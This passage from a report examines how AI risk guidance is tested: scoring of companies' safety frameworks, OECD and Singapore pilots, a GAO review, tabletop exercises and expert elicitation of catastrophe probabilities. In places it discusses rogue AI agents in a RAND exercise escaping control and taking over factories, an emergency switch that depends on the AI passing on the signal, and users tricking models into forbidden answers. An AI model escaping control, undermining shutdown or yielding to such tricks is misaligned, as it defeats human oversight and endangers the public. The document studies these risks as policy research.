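SaferAI came closest. One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team "iterated until disagreements were minimal", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. This probably made the scores more consistent, but the final scores can't show how far people agree when they work alone, because a reviewer who has already seen a score of 50%, with reasons, is less likely to choose 25%.

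The researchers accept that reasonable people might disagree about where "partially addressed" ends and "moderately addressed" begins. As a safeguard, they published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, over 100,000 words in all. Other researchers could measure agreement by scoring the frameworks without looking at SaferAI's answers, then comparing their scores with the published ones. Weighted kappa would suit the seven-step scale because it treats a disagreement between 25% and 50% as smaller than one between 0% and 100%.

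The number of ratings also affects how precise the estimate is. In the example, the 95% margin of error around 0.375 is about 0.21 either way. With only the 36 ratings of the first Berkeley test, it would be about 0.35, too wide to distinguish poor agreement from good. With 780 ratings, it would be about 0.08 if the ratings were independent.

### Are high scorers safer?

Even perfect agreement between raters would not show that companies with high scores are less likely to cause a catastrophe. SaferAI's researchers write that moving from the median to the peer ceiling could make companies substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks go with lower risk, but their study does not test that assumption.

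There are two reasons to doubt that the link is strong. The first is that the criteria cover whether a company has made a commitment, not how good it is. None of the companies specified a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often users can trick a model into giving forbidden answers. SaferAI's example of a good target is a success rate below 1% for such tricks. A target of "below 60%" would also be measurable, but far less safe.

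Companies also may not do what they promise. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, despite committing to share evaluation results. SaferAI still gave xAI's framework 75% for reporting risks publicly, because it was scoring the text. Scores can also be too low, since a company may do more than it writes down. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, which gives their lawyers a reason to keep commitments vague.

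Researchers could test the link by comparing scores with the results of independent attacks on each company's safeguards. With twelve companies, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. Even then, wealth might explain the correlation, because rich companies might be better at both writing policies and building safeguards.

Scoring is more convincing as a way to track changes in one company's promises, because the criteria stay the same while the document changes. For example, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that would oversee its decisions, while version 3.0 mentions only an "appropriate governance function". The framework's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research previously gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example, and now refers to "historical rates". xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds,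 which Grok 4 exceeded in tests of hacking ability. The final version, published a month after Grok 4's release, omitted them. Practice inside these companies may not have changed, but outsiders now have fewer specific commitments to hold them to.

### Borrowing from older industries

One objection to SaferAI's criteria is that they borrow practices from nuclear power and aviation that may not suit AI. Reactors and airliners change slowly, and their operators have learned from decades of accidents, while AI companies have neither advantage. If the borrowed practices don't work for AI, a low score might reflect flaws in the criteria rather than in the company's risk management.

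SaferAI concedes that AI may need approaches that don't exist yet, but argues that regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries, so it is worth measuring how far the companies are from providing it. Its researchers add that some AI harms could be irreversible, which leaves less room to learn from accidents. This is a good reason to start from what other industries have already learned. An outside standard also prevents the best company in a weak group from looking adequate merely because its competitors are worse.

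The objection is strongest for criteria on competition. SaferAI marks companies down if they allow themselves to relax their safeguards when a competitor lacks them, since every company could then use the others as an excuse. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company while others use weaker safeguards. Nuclear plant operators rarely face this problem, because their regulator can also shut down competing plants.

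All twelve companies scored zero for stating a numerical limit on the risk they accept, expressed as probability multiplied by severity. Companies can't yet estimate those probabilities reliably, so one that wanted a better score could publish a number with little evidence for it. That might mislead people more than admitting that it doesn't know.

Governance practices are better suited to borrowing from other industries. Internal auditors and risk officers exist partly to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety, and AI companies face much the same pressure as banks. The peer ceiling was also highest for governance, at 75%, so AI companies have at least been able to put such arrangements in writing. SaferAI suggests that the problem in governance is adoption, while in risk analysis the methods may still have to be invented.

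But having the right committee is not enough. Large banks had risk officers before the 2008 financial crisis. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and advises the company's leaders. Those leaders can override the group, and the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. Outsiders can read that the power exists, but the company would have to rehearse such a decision with its leaders to find out how they would use it under pressure.

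## What do pilots and emergency exercises with the intended users show?

In a rehearsal or a pilot, the intended users carry out the guidance, which can expose problems that reviewers miss. For example, a company team told to set a risk-tolerance threshold may spend three days arguing about what to measure, pick a number that nobody can justify, or leave the box empty, even if a reviewer took less than a minute to call the instruction clear. The organisers can record the hours, errors, skipped steps and final decision.

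### Pilots by the OECD and Singapore

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, then drafted a form for these organisations to report how they follow the code. In July 2024 the OECD (2024) invited them to test the form by answering questions based on the code's 11 actions.

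The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) reports feedback from the 20 organisations in ten countries that had responded by 6 September. Fourteen wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions, 13 wanted more flexible formatting, and 12 wanted clearer instructions, with word limits and examples. Nine asked for explanations of ambiguous terms such as "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". Six didn't know how the OECD would use and share their answers, and four of those worried about exposing confidential information.

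The request for definitions matters most for catastrophic risk. If two companies have different ideas of an unreasonable risk, both can truthfully report that they have none, and a reader will learn very little by comparing their reports.

Twenty participants may seem too few, but they are enough to find common faults. If a fault affects a share p of users, the probability that at least one of n participants encounters it is

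1 − (1 − p)^n

With 20 participants, the chance of finding a fault is 88% if it affects one user in ten, but only 18% if it affects one in 100. These figures hold only if the participants resemble the eventual users, which was only partly true here. The 20 included academic institutions and consulting firms that work on AI compliance, and some of these may never have to fill in the real form.

The OECD describes the pilot as a way to "refine and assess the effectiveness" of the form, but the findings are opinions on usability from participants who had used it, with no figures for how long it took or how many questions people skipped or misread. The findings don't mention any particular catastrophic danger, such as biological weapons or loss of control. The OECD kept the pilot answers confidential to encourage candour, so outsiders can't check whether participants who found the form clear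 had understood it correctly.

The G7 promised to consider the feedback. The final version came out on 7 February 2025, and the first reports, from 19 companies, appeared that April, according to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in the same month as the final G7 form, required much more work from its participants. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), each application had to be live or heading for release, and an outside firm had to test the application itself, not just the underlying model. The pilot tested a practice rather than a finished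 document, because the organisers wanted to learn enough about outside testing to write guidance on it.

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that participants found it easy to run tests and calculate scores, but hard to know which tests to run and how to interpret the results. None of them had suitable test data ready. According to the Foundation's *What’s next?*, participants later asked for standards under which two testers examining the same system would reach the same result. The kappa calculations above measure this kind of reliability, which participants evidently thought was lacking after doing the testing themselves.

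IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide to testing products built on large language models, drew on the pilot and on a consultation in which more than 60 companies commented. The 2025 draft covered four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. The final version also covers bias in decisions. The pilot may have prompted this addition, since several participants had named unfair bias as a priority and one had tested a hiring tool for it. IMDA doesn't attribute the addition to any one source. Singapore has since proposed an international testing standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that builds on the guide, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

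Almost none of this concerned catastrophic risk. The organisers deliberately focused on the reliability of finished products, such as an airport's virtual concierge and a hospital tool for summarising medical reports, rather than the safety of general models. Inaccuracy was a priority in at least 15 of the 17 cases. Some methods may still be useful for testing catastrophic risk, since tricks that make an airport chatbot misbehave can resemble those that get weapons advice from a more capable model. But the organisers chose not to see any test results, so they couldn't say how many faults the testers found or whether anyone fixed them.

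Government AI safety institutes have run a pilot closer to the most capable models. The American, British and Singaporean members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes led a joint test of an open model to work out how institutes in different countries could test models together. This was a trial of test methods and did not involve developers following risk guidance.

### What government agencies left out

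Users may behave differently once guidance is in force and they have a deadline. In October 2023 a US executive order gave nine federal agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI to critical infrastructure, such as water, energy and finance. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) supplied guidance and a template. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, then compared all 17 assessments with six activities that it considered basic to any such exercise. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports these results:

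| Activity | Fully done, of 17 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | Two were incomplete, one of them lacking its sources and constraints |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | Nothing |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | Sixteen were incomplete and one had nothing; only one gave any likelihood |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None combined likelihood with severity |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | One had nothing |
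| Match those measures to risks | 0 | Seven were incomplete and ten had nothing |

The agencies listed more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, but only one assessment discussed how likely any harm was. This is a serious omission for catastrophic risk. Even if an agency knows that an AI-assisted attack on the water supply would be disastrous, it can't sensibly decide how much to spend on preventing one without some idea of whether the yearly chance is nearer one in ten or one in 10,000.

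GAO's three reasons are that the agencies had little time, had little data because AI was changing so fast, and had incomplete guidance from DHS. The template from late 2023 left out likelihood, the level of risk, and the matching of measures to risks. These are the same parts that no agency completed, and most said they had followed the template.

This match suggests that people do what a form requires and little more, but the missing parts were also the hardest. Lack of data could explain why agencies didn't estimate likelihood, whether or not the form asked for it. It explains the last activity less well, because an agency doesn't need statistics to write down which danger a backup system is meant to address. Incomplete guidance is a better explanation for that omission, though GAO adds that agencies had trouble matching measures to risks because they had not yet evaluated the risks. A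 short pilot with two or three agencies would probably have exposed the gap before all nine did the work.

DHS corrected part of the problem in August 2024 with a new template, which included matching measures to uses of AI and some quantification of risk through percentages or rankings. According to GAO, the template still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. A DHS framework that November covered the size of an impact but not its likelihood. DHS agreed to fix the remaining gaps and expected to finish by 31 March 2025.

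As of February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with completion expected on 31 March 2027. DHS blamed the delay on a wider review of infrastructure policy, which had paused the relevant work. If DHS meets the new date, complete guidance on how to do the assessments will arrive more than three years after the first ones.

GAO's review is stronger evidence than the two pilots in one way, because the agencies were doing required work and the auditors read what they produced. But the auditors, like SaferAI's raters, checked whether each element was present, not how good it was. GAO had experts, including some at DHS, review its six activities, so even this review of real use depended partly on expert opinion about what a good assessment contains.

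### Rehearsing an AI emergency

People rarely use emergency guidance in their ordinary work, so organisations rehearse it. In a tabletop exercise, officials or company staff discuss what they would do in an invented crisis while a facilitator gives them updates.

CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, ran the clearest example of an exercise that doubled as a pilot. The *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises on security incidents that involve AI. In the second, AI companies and infrastructure operators tried out a draft playbook for working with the government during such an incident. The first lasted four hours, and part of the task was to agree on vocabulary, CyberScoop reported. "AI incident" could mean an attack on an AI system or a threat that AI creates to another system, and organisations that use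 the term differently could lose time in a real emergency. CISA said it would put the lessons into the playbook, but it does not list what it changed.

RAND, the American research organisation, has run many more exercises, usually without a draft document to test. By October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND had counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, which took over 1,400 hours of players' time.

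*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, they heard that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

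The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to quickly deter further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. These responses would have been hard to combine, so some players looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

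The players also lacked basic information. In all four runs, they wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines but didn't know which ones those were, whether the government could do it, or how to coordinate with the companies that made and operated them. When they tried to decide which infrastructure to disconnect first, they fell back on DHS's list of critical sectors. The AI risk assessments for those sectors might have helped them rank the infrastructure, but the 2024 assessments contained no levels of risk.

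*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a later series that took a similar approach in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second half, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

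The officials had no agreed point at which a series of attacks becomes a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. International negotiations moved too slowly to help. Shamir and colleagues list priorities that follow from these problems, including agreeing on escalation thresholds in advance and reviewing how exposed important systems are. These are recommendations, not changes that a government has made to its plans.

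Exercises are good at exposing unclear authority, missing contacts and slow escalation, which are easy to miss in written instructions that look complete. Such findings hold up even if the scenario is far-fetched. If nobody in the room knows who can order a robot maker to disable its products, that is a gap whether the attacker is a rogue AI, a foreign government or a lone hacker. It is also easy to fix in advance.

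### The designers choose the emergency

Other findings depend much more on the script. Attribution was bound to dominate the first half of Robot Insurgency because the designers withheld the attacker's identity. Similarly, the European officials worried about downloadable models after the designers introduced one. Smith and colleagues say they chose to "lean into the risk of the loss of control" because people often describe that risk as very large. That is a reasonable way to explore a neglected danger, but the players' concern about the danger is not independent evidence that it is likely.

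Exercise designers also tend to choose events that fit into two hours and call for a decision. They would struggle to stage a slow catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human influence over important institutions, in which no single day looks like a crisis. A government that had rehearsed only cyberattacks might handle them well but remain unprepared for anything else.

RAND has reduced this problem by varying its scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus led to a pandemic. If players facing a virus and players facing rogue agents ask for the same capability, the request is less likely to result from one particular script. It could still result from the format, since players don't have to pay for the new capabilities they request.

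The players may not be the intended users either. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had a single official among 12 players, while another consisted entirely of officials. RAND wanted a variety of perspectives, which is useful for generating ideas. But a real defence secretary might not hesitate where a junior analyst playing the role does.

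Most of these exercises also begin after prevention has failed. They can show whether officials would respond well, but they reveal little about guidance meant to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. A company could rehearse the release decision too, by giving its leaders invented test results just above their own risk threshold and telling them that a competitor will release a similar model within days. Observers would see whether the leaders stop the release, ask for another test or reinterpret the threshold.

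### A pilot with a control group

Neither the pilots nor the exercises show whether people do better with guidance than without it. Participants may find a hazard because the guidance helped them or because they had a day to look. The randomised trial suggested earlier, in which only half the teams use the guidance, could distinguish these explanations. The trial would be easier to score if the organisers planted the hazards.

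The exercise would use a detailed file on a fictional AI system, covering its design, test results, safeguards and release plan, with ten serious hazards hidden in it. One might be an emergency switch that works only if the AI system passes on the signal. Another might be a reassuring score on a weapons test whose answers were in the training data. Teams of actual company staff would all get the same number of hours and be scored on how many of the ten hazards they find.

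Several details would decide whether the result meant anything:

- The people who plant the hazards should not have written the guidance or work from its list of dangers. Otherwise they will test whether teams can copy a list. Some hazards should fall outside the guidance altogether, because a checklist may lead people to stop looking once they reach the end.
- The other teams should receive a general risk-management document of similar length, since any set of instructions might make people more careful.
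- The file should include alarming but harmless features, and scorers should count false alarms. A team that flags everything will find all ten hazards and be no use to anyone.
- Scorers should not know which teams had the guidance.
- Each team should finish by deciding whether to release the system, and some teams should receive a version that is safe to release. Finding a hazard does little good if the team then approves the release anyway.

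Such a trial would be small. The number of teams needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number of hazards found varies between teams, and d is the difference that the organisers want to detect. As before, 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. Suppose that teams without the guidance find four hazards on average, teams with it find six, and σ is two. Then n is about 16, so 32 teams of four people could do the whole trial in a day or two. Comparing rates of actual catastrophes would take thousands of company-years.

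Organisers can also use planted hazards to estimate how many real ones the teams have missed, a method that software engineers call error seeding. Suppose they use the file of a real system instead and add ten hazards to it. Between them, the teams find six of the ten, along with 12 genuine hazards. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the teams have also found 60% of the genuine ones, so there are 12 / 0.6 = 20 in total and eight are still hidden. Planted hazards are probably easier to find, because someone had to think of them first, so the true number is likely to be higher.

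The trial as a whole has the same limitation, because it measures how well guidance helps people find dangers that the organisers could imagine, and the worst catastrophe may come from one that they couldn't. Teams that know they are in a trial may also search harder than a tired product group would before a launch. Even so, a clear result would be better evidence of effectiveness than any number of favourable comments. A null result would also be useful, since guidance that doesn't help people find ten hidden hazards is unlikely to help them find one that nobody has thought of.

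None of the organisations above reports having run its pilot or exercise this way. A randomised trial of AI risk guidance may exist elsewhere, but the guidance documents and evaluations discussed so far do not rely on one. The idea has some support in the neighbouring field of AI and nuclear weapons, where the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* urges governments and funders to invest in experimental wargames as a source of evidence about how people behave under pressure.

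RAND's programme shows that it is feasible to run enough exercises for such a comparison. If half of its 52 runs had included escalation thresholds agreed in advance, with the scenarios balanced between the two halves, RAND could have measured whether those thresholds speed up a decision. If the time groups take to declare a national crisis has a standard deviation of 15 minutes, 26 runs in each half would be enough to detect a difference of about 12 minutes.

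## How are experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk collected?

An exercise can show whether officials know what to do after an AI-assisted attack, but not how likely the attack is. Guidance often depends on such probabilities, which companies and governments need to rank risks, check whether a risk exceeds a threshold, and judge whether their safeguards are enough. Because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate these probabilities, they have to ask experts to estimate them.

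Some of these uses need more accurate estimates than others. Suppose experts put one risk at 21% and another at 18%, and both figures are three times too high. The experts have still ranked the risks correctly. But a company that stops any project with a risk above 10% would stop one that its own rules allowed, because the true risks are 7% and 6%. Judging safeguards requires two estimates, one with the safeguards and one without, and the experts must all have the same safeguards in mind.

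### The Delphi method

The Delphi method collects experts' estimates through several rounds of anonymous questionnaires instead of a meeting, where the most senior or most confident person may determine the group's answer. Each expert first gives an estimate and the reasons for it. The organisers then send everyone the spread of estimates and the reasons, without names, and the experts answer again.

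Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with an eminent colleague or change their minds without embarrassment. Their reasons matter as much as their numbers. An expert who sees that most colleagues chose 5% learns only that they disagree, unless the colleagues also give a reason that can be checked, such as a safeguard having failed in recent tests. Saeri and colleagues add that repeated rounds remove disagreement that arises only because experts have read a definition differently.

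Some conformity can remain, because an expert who sees that everyone else is near 5% may move towards that figure without any new reason. So if the estimates are closer together in the last round, that is only weak evidence that they are closer to the truth.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi procedure in which the experts also talk to each other. It grew out of Australian government requests for better advice on biosecurity. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend a varied panel of about 10 to 20 people and describe four steps:

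1. Investigate: experts study the questions and make private estimates. They may consult anyone except other panel members, so they can't anchor on a colleague's number (start from it and stay too close to it).
2. Discuss: the organisers show the panel all the estimates under code names. A facilitator asks what could make the true value higher or lower, which pushes members to consider evidence against their own view. They also sort out any wording they had read differently.
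3. Estimate: each expert makes a second private estimate, so nobody has to defend the first one in public.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates with a formula, which gives a forceful speaker no more weight than a quiet one.

The panel never has to agree on an answer, which reduces the pressure towards groupthink. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* gives this as one reason for using the protocol to predict whether published social science findings would replicate.

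The order of the questions also matters. For each quantity, the organisers ask for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. Finally, they ask how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the range contains the true value.

People who start with a best guess tend to stay near it and give too narrow a range. Starting with the extremes makes them think about how the value could be very low or very high before they commit to an estimate. The word "plausible" discourages useless limits such as 0% and 100%. The confidence question is meant to reduce overconfidence. Hemming and colleagues cite research that found experts are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when they are told to give, for example, an 80% range. An answer below 50% would mean the truth is more likely to be outside the range than inside it, which experts rarely believe.

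When experts estimate the probability of a single event, the organisers drop the question about how confident they are in the estimate. An expert's estimate of a 5% chance that AI will cause a million deaths by 2030 already expresses a degree of belief, so asking for confidence in it would mean asking for the probability of a probability. The question makes more sense for a quantity that could in principle be measured, such as the share of ransomware attacks that get past antivirus software.

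Since experts choose different confidence levels, the organisers convert their ranges to a common one. If B is the best guess, L and U the lowest and highest values, C the expert's confidence and S the common level, the new limits are

B − (B − L) × S/C and B + (U − B) × S/C

If an expert gives a best guess of 10% and a range of 4% to 20% with 60% confidence, rescaling the range to 80% confidence would widen it to 2% to 23%. Rescaling works less well for rare events. With a best guess of 1%, a range of 0.2% to 5% and 50% confidence, the rescaled lower limit would be −0.28%. The organisers would replace it with zero, although the expert had not called the event impossible.

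A panel's estimates of the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, a pest, on one part of the Great Barrier Reef show why the discussion is useful. All but one of the experts estimated 0.5 or less, but the remaining estimate was so high that the panel's mean was 10.16. After the discussion, only three people changed their answers, including the expert who gave the high estimate, and the mean fell to 0.32. The true density, which divers can eventually measure, was 0.14. Hemming and colleagues advise against deleting an outlying estimate unless it is clearly wrong, because the person who gave it may know something that the others don't.

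(The protocol also did well in a larger trial on the reef, which Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, describe.)

### The study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran the largest Delphi study of AI risks, in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. Of the 826 people invited through the two recruitment channels where the team could track responses, 163 (20%) took part.

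The questionnaire covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI pursuing its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This avoids asking a specialist in biological weapons about job losses. But the study acknowledges that people who choose to study a danger may be more worried about it than others are.

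For each risk, experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. For example, an expert could put 10 points on negligible, 20 on minor, 30 on substantial, 25 on severe and 15 on catastrophic. This is more informative than a single rating, because two experts who both consider "substantial" the most likely outcome may disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe. After each round, the organisers showed the experts the anonymous comments and charts of the group's answers, with summaries written by AI.

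Before the study began, six experts piloted the whole questionnaire while saying their thoughts aloud. The draft had counted a loss of more than USD 10 billion as catastrophic. The testers thought this was too low, and some AI-related risks, such as cybercrime, may already cost more than that each year. The team raised the threshold to USD 100 billion, which created the gap between "severe" and "catastrophic" losses noted earlier.

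The Delphi study applied its consensus rule to experts' ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it, but not to their probability estimates. Consensus required at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale. It also required a minimum share of ratings to be exactly on the median, which the paper gives as more than 60% in one place and more than 50% in another. If 55 of 100 experts chose 4, 40 chose 3 or 5, and five chose 1 or 2, the group would have reached consensus under the 50% threshold but not the 60% threshold.

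The study reports the panel's average probability for each risk. Under "business as usual", in which organisations continue existing practices but add no AI-specific mitigations, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Under a second scenario, which assumed "pragmatic mitigations", five risks were still above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

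The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
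| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

These figures are too close together to rank firmly. The five average severities lie within 0.05 points of each other, and the confidence intervals for the top four probabilities overlap widely. The intervals also reflect only the uncertainty from asking these experts rather than others like them, and don't account for the possibility that the whole field is wrong.

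The ranking also depends on the question asked. When all 272 experts chose the three risks that worried them most, large-scale disinformation and influence came third, picked by 22%, though it is not among the five most severe risks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern and twentieth by severity. The probability of the worst level of harm is the most relevant measure for guidance on catastrophes, because likely but moderate harm can also produce a high average severity.

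The experts did not estimate the combined probability of the risks, and adding up their separate estimates would be a mistake. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If they were all different descriptions of the same event, it would be 10%. Many of the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

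Saeri and colleagues compare single risks with a threshold. Citing American guidelines on dams, they write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. Even if the estimate for dangerous capabilities were ten times too high, the risk would still be about 2% in five years, far more than most people would accept from a dam.

### Why the second scenario does not test guidance

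The experts' estimate of the risk from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12% with pragmatic mitigations, a reduction of 44%. The questionnaire described the mitigations only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI" and did not name any, so the reduction is not an estimate of how well guidance would work.

The team kept the description short because a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored experts on a number whose practical meaning they couldn't judge. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different sets of policies. Suppose half of the panel pictured compulsory outside testing and put the risk at 4%, while the other half pictured voluntary pledges and put it at 20%. The average would be 12%, which isn't either group's estimate and doesn't correspond to either policy.

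The baseline is also unclear. "Existing practices" in late 2025 already included frontier safety frameworks and the EU Code of Practice, so both scenarios include any protection these provide, and the difference between the scenarios reflects whatever else the experts imagined. The largest reductions were mostly for risks that started high. Experts may consider those risks easier to reduce, or high estimates may simply have further to fall. The study provides no way to tell which explanation is correct.

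To test guidance, organisers would have to name it in the question. They could ask for the probability of catastrophic harm if every leading developer followed the minimum steps of the Berkeley profile from next January, and the probability if none did. Uuk and colleagues named the measures in their survey, but asked only whether those measures would reduce risk, not by how much. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study of mitigations. Its results would still be opinions, but the experts would all be judging the same mitigations.

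### Splitting a risk into parts

To estimate the risk from "dangerous capabilities", an expert has to consider everything from hackers to rogue AI at once. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break risks into smaller parts instead. They work at SaferAI, the group that scored companies' safety frameworks. They choose specific scenarios, such as a criminal gang attacking small businesses with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). They then estimate the expected yearly damage as

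number of gangs × attempts per gang × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product, because the attackers have to get through several stages, such as breaking in, running their own code, gaining an administrator's privileges and collecting data. Suppose there are 100 gangs, each making 20 attempts a year, with success rates of 50%, 60%, 50% and 80% at the four stages. An attempt then succeeds 12% of the time. At USD 200,000 per success, the expected damage is USD 48 million a year. If AI allows each gang to make 30 attempts and raises the first success rate to 75%, the damage rises to USD 108 million. (All these numbers are invented.)

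Smaller parts are easier to estimate, and they show where a safeguard would help most. But if experts imagine different methods of attack at each stage, the combined estimate may not match any attack that someone would carry out. A detailed model may also leave out routes that an expert judging the whole attack would have implicitly allowed for.

The team first estimates each factor for a world in which attackers get no meaningful help from AI, using crime statistics, incident reports and case studies. A specialist then reviews the figures. To test this review, the team secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities in one model and the reasons given for them. For example, they replaced a 90% chance of collecting the victim's data with 25%. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the team had warned that the scenario might contain false values. The published log also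 covers only the three changes, so readers can't tell whether the reviewer doubted some of the genuine figures too.

The organisers then link the factors to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what AI can do. They pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they ask experts to imagine a model that reliably solves it but nothing harder, and to estimate the factor if the gang had full access to that model. Joining the answers gives a curve that relates benchmark score to estimated risk. A developer could then test a new model on the benchmark and read its estimated risk off the curve, without consulting the experts again. But once a model can solve the hardest task, the curve can't show how much more dangerous its successors are.

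Finally, a computer draws random values from the experts' ranges thousands of times and calculates the damage each time, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. This produces a spread of possible damage instead of one number.

### Fifty estimates from each expert

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, but tried it with human experts on only one, a ransomware attack on small businesses. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, making 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and a confidence level, with written reasons, so there were 200 numbers to provide. The experts had to go through the questions twice, with an online workshop in between.

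The IDEA guide recommends no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day, so one round would take about three days of solid work. In practice, the process takes weeks or months of part-time work. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The team had already shortened the list to ten factors by leaving out any stage at which attackers succeed at least 85% of the time without AI, because AI could not raise those rates much.

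Some answers may reflect the burden on the experts. One expert gave the same estimate at all five capability levels for one factor. Another apparently overlooked the starting value without AI and gave a figure three times lower. The experts also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a guess about the number of gangs has no upper limit.

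Murray and colleagues departed from Hemming and colleagues' IDEA guide in one respect, by giving experts past attack rates, incident reports and similar cases at the start. The guide recommends holding back background information until after the first round, so that experts don't all anchor on the same figures. Providing it earlier may be unavoidable with 50 unfamiliar questions, but it means that when experts agree in the first round, their judgments are less independent than they look.

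### Language models as simulated experts

The nine models together require thousands of estimates, too many for human panels, so Murray and colleagues also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a substitute. They gave it five personas with different backgrounds in cybersecurity, such as someone who leads simulated attacks on large companies. As each persona, the model analysed the benchmark task, estimated the factor and criticised its own answer. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

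On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The model multiplies its factors together, so these differences compound, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times higher than the simulated experts'. A regulator with a limit on total damage might therefore reach opposite decisions depending on which panel it used.

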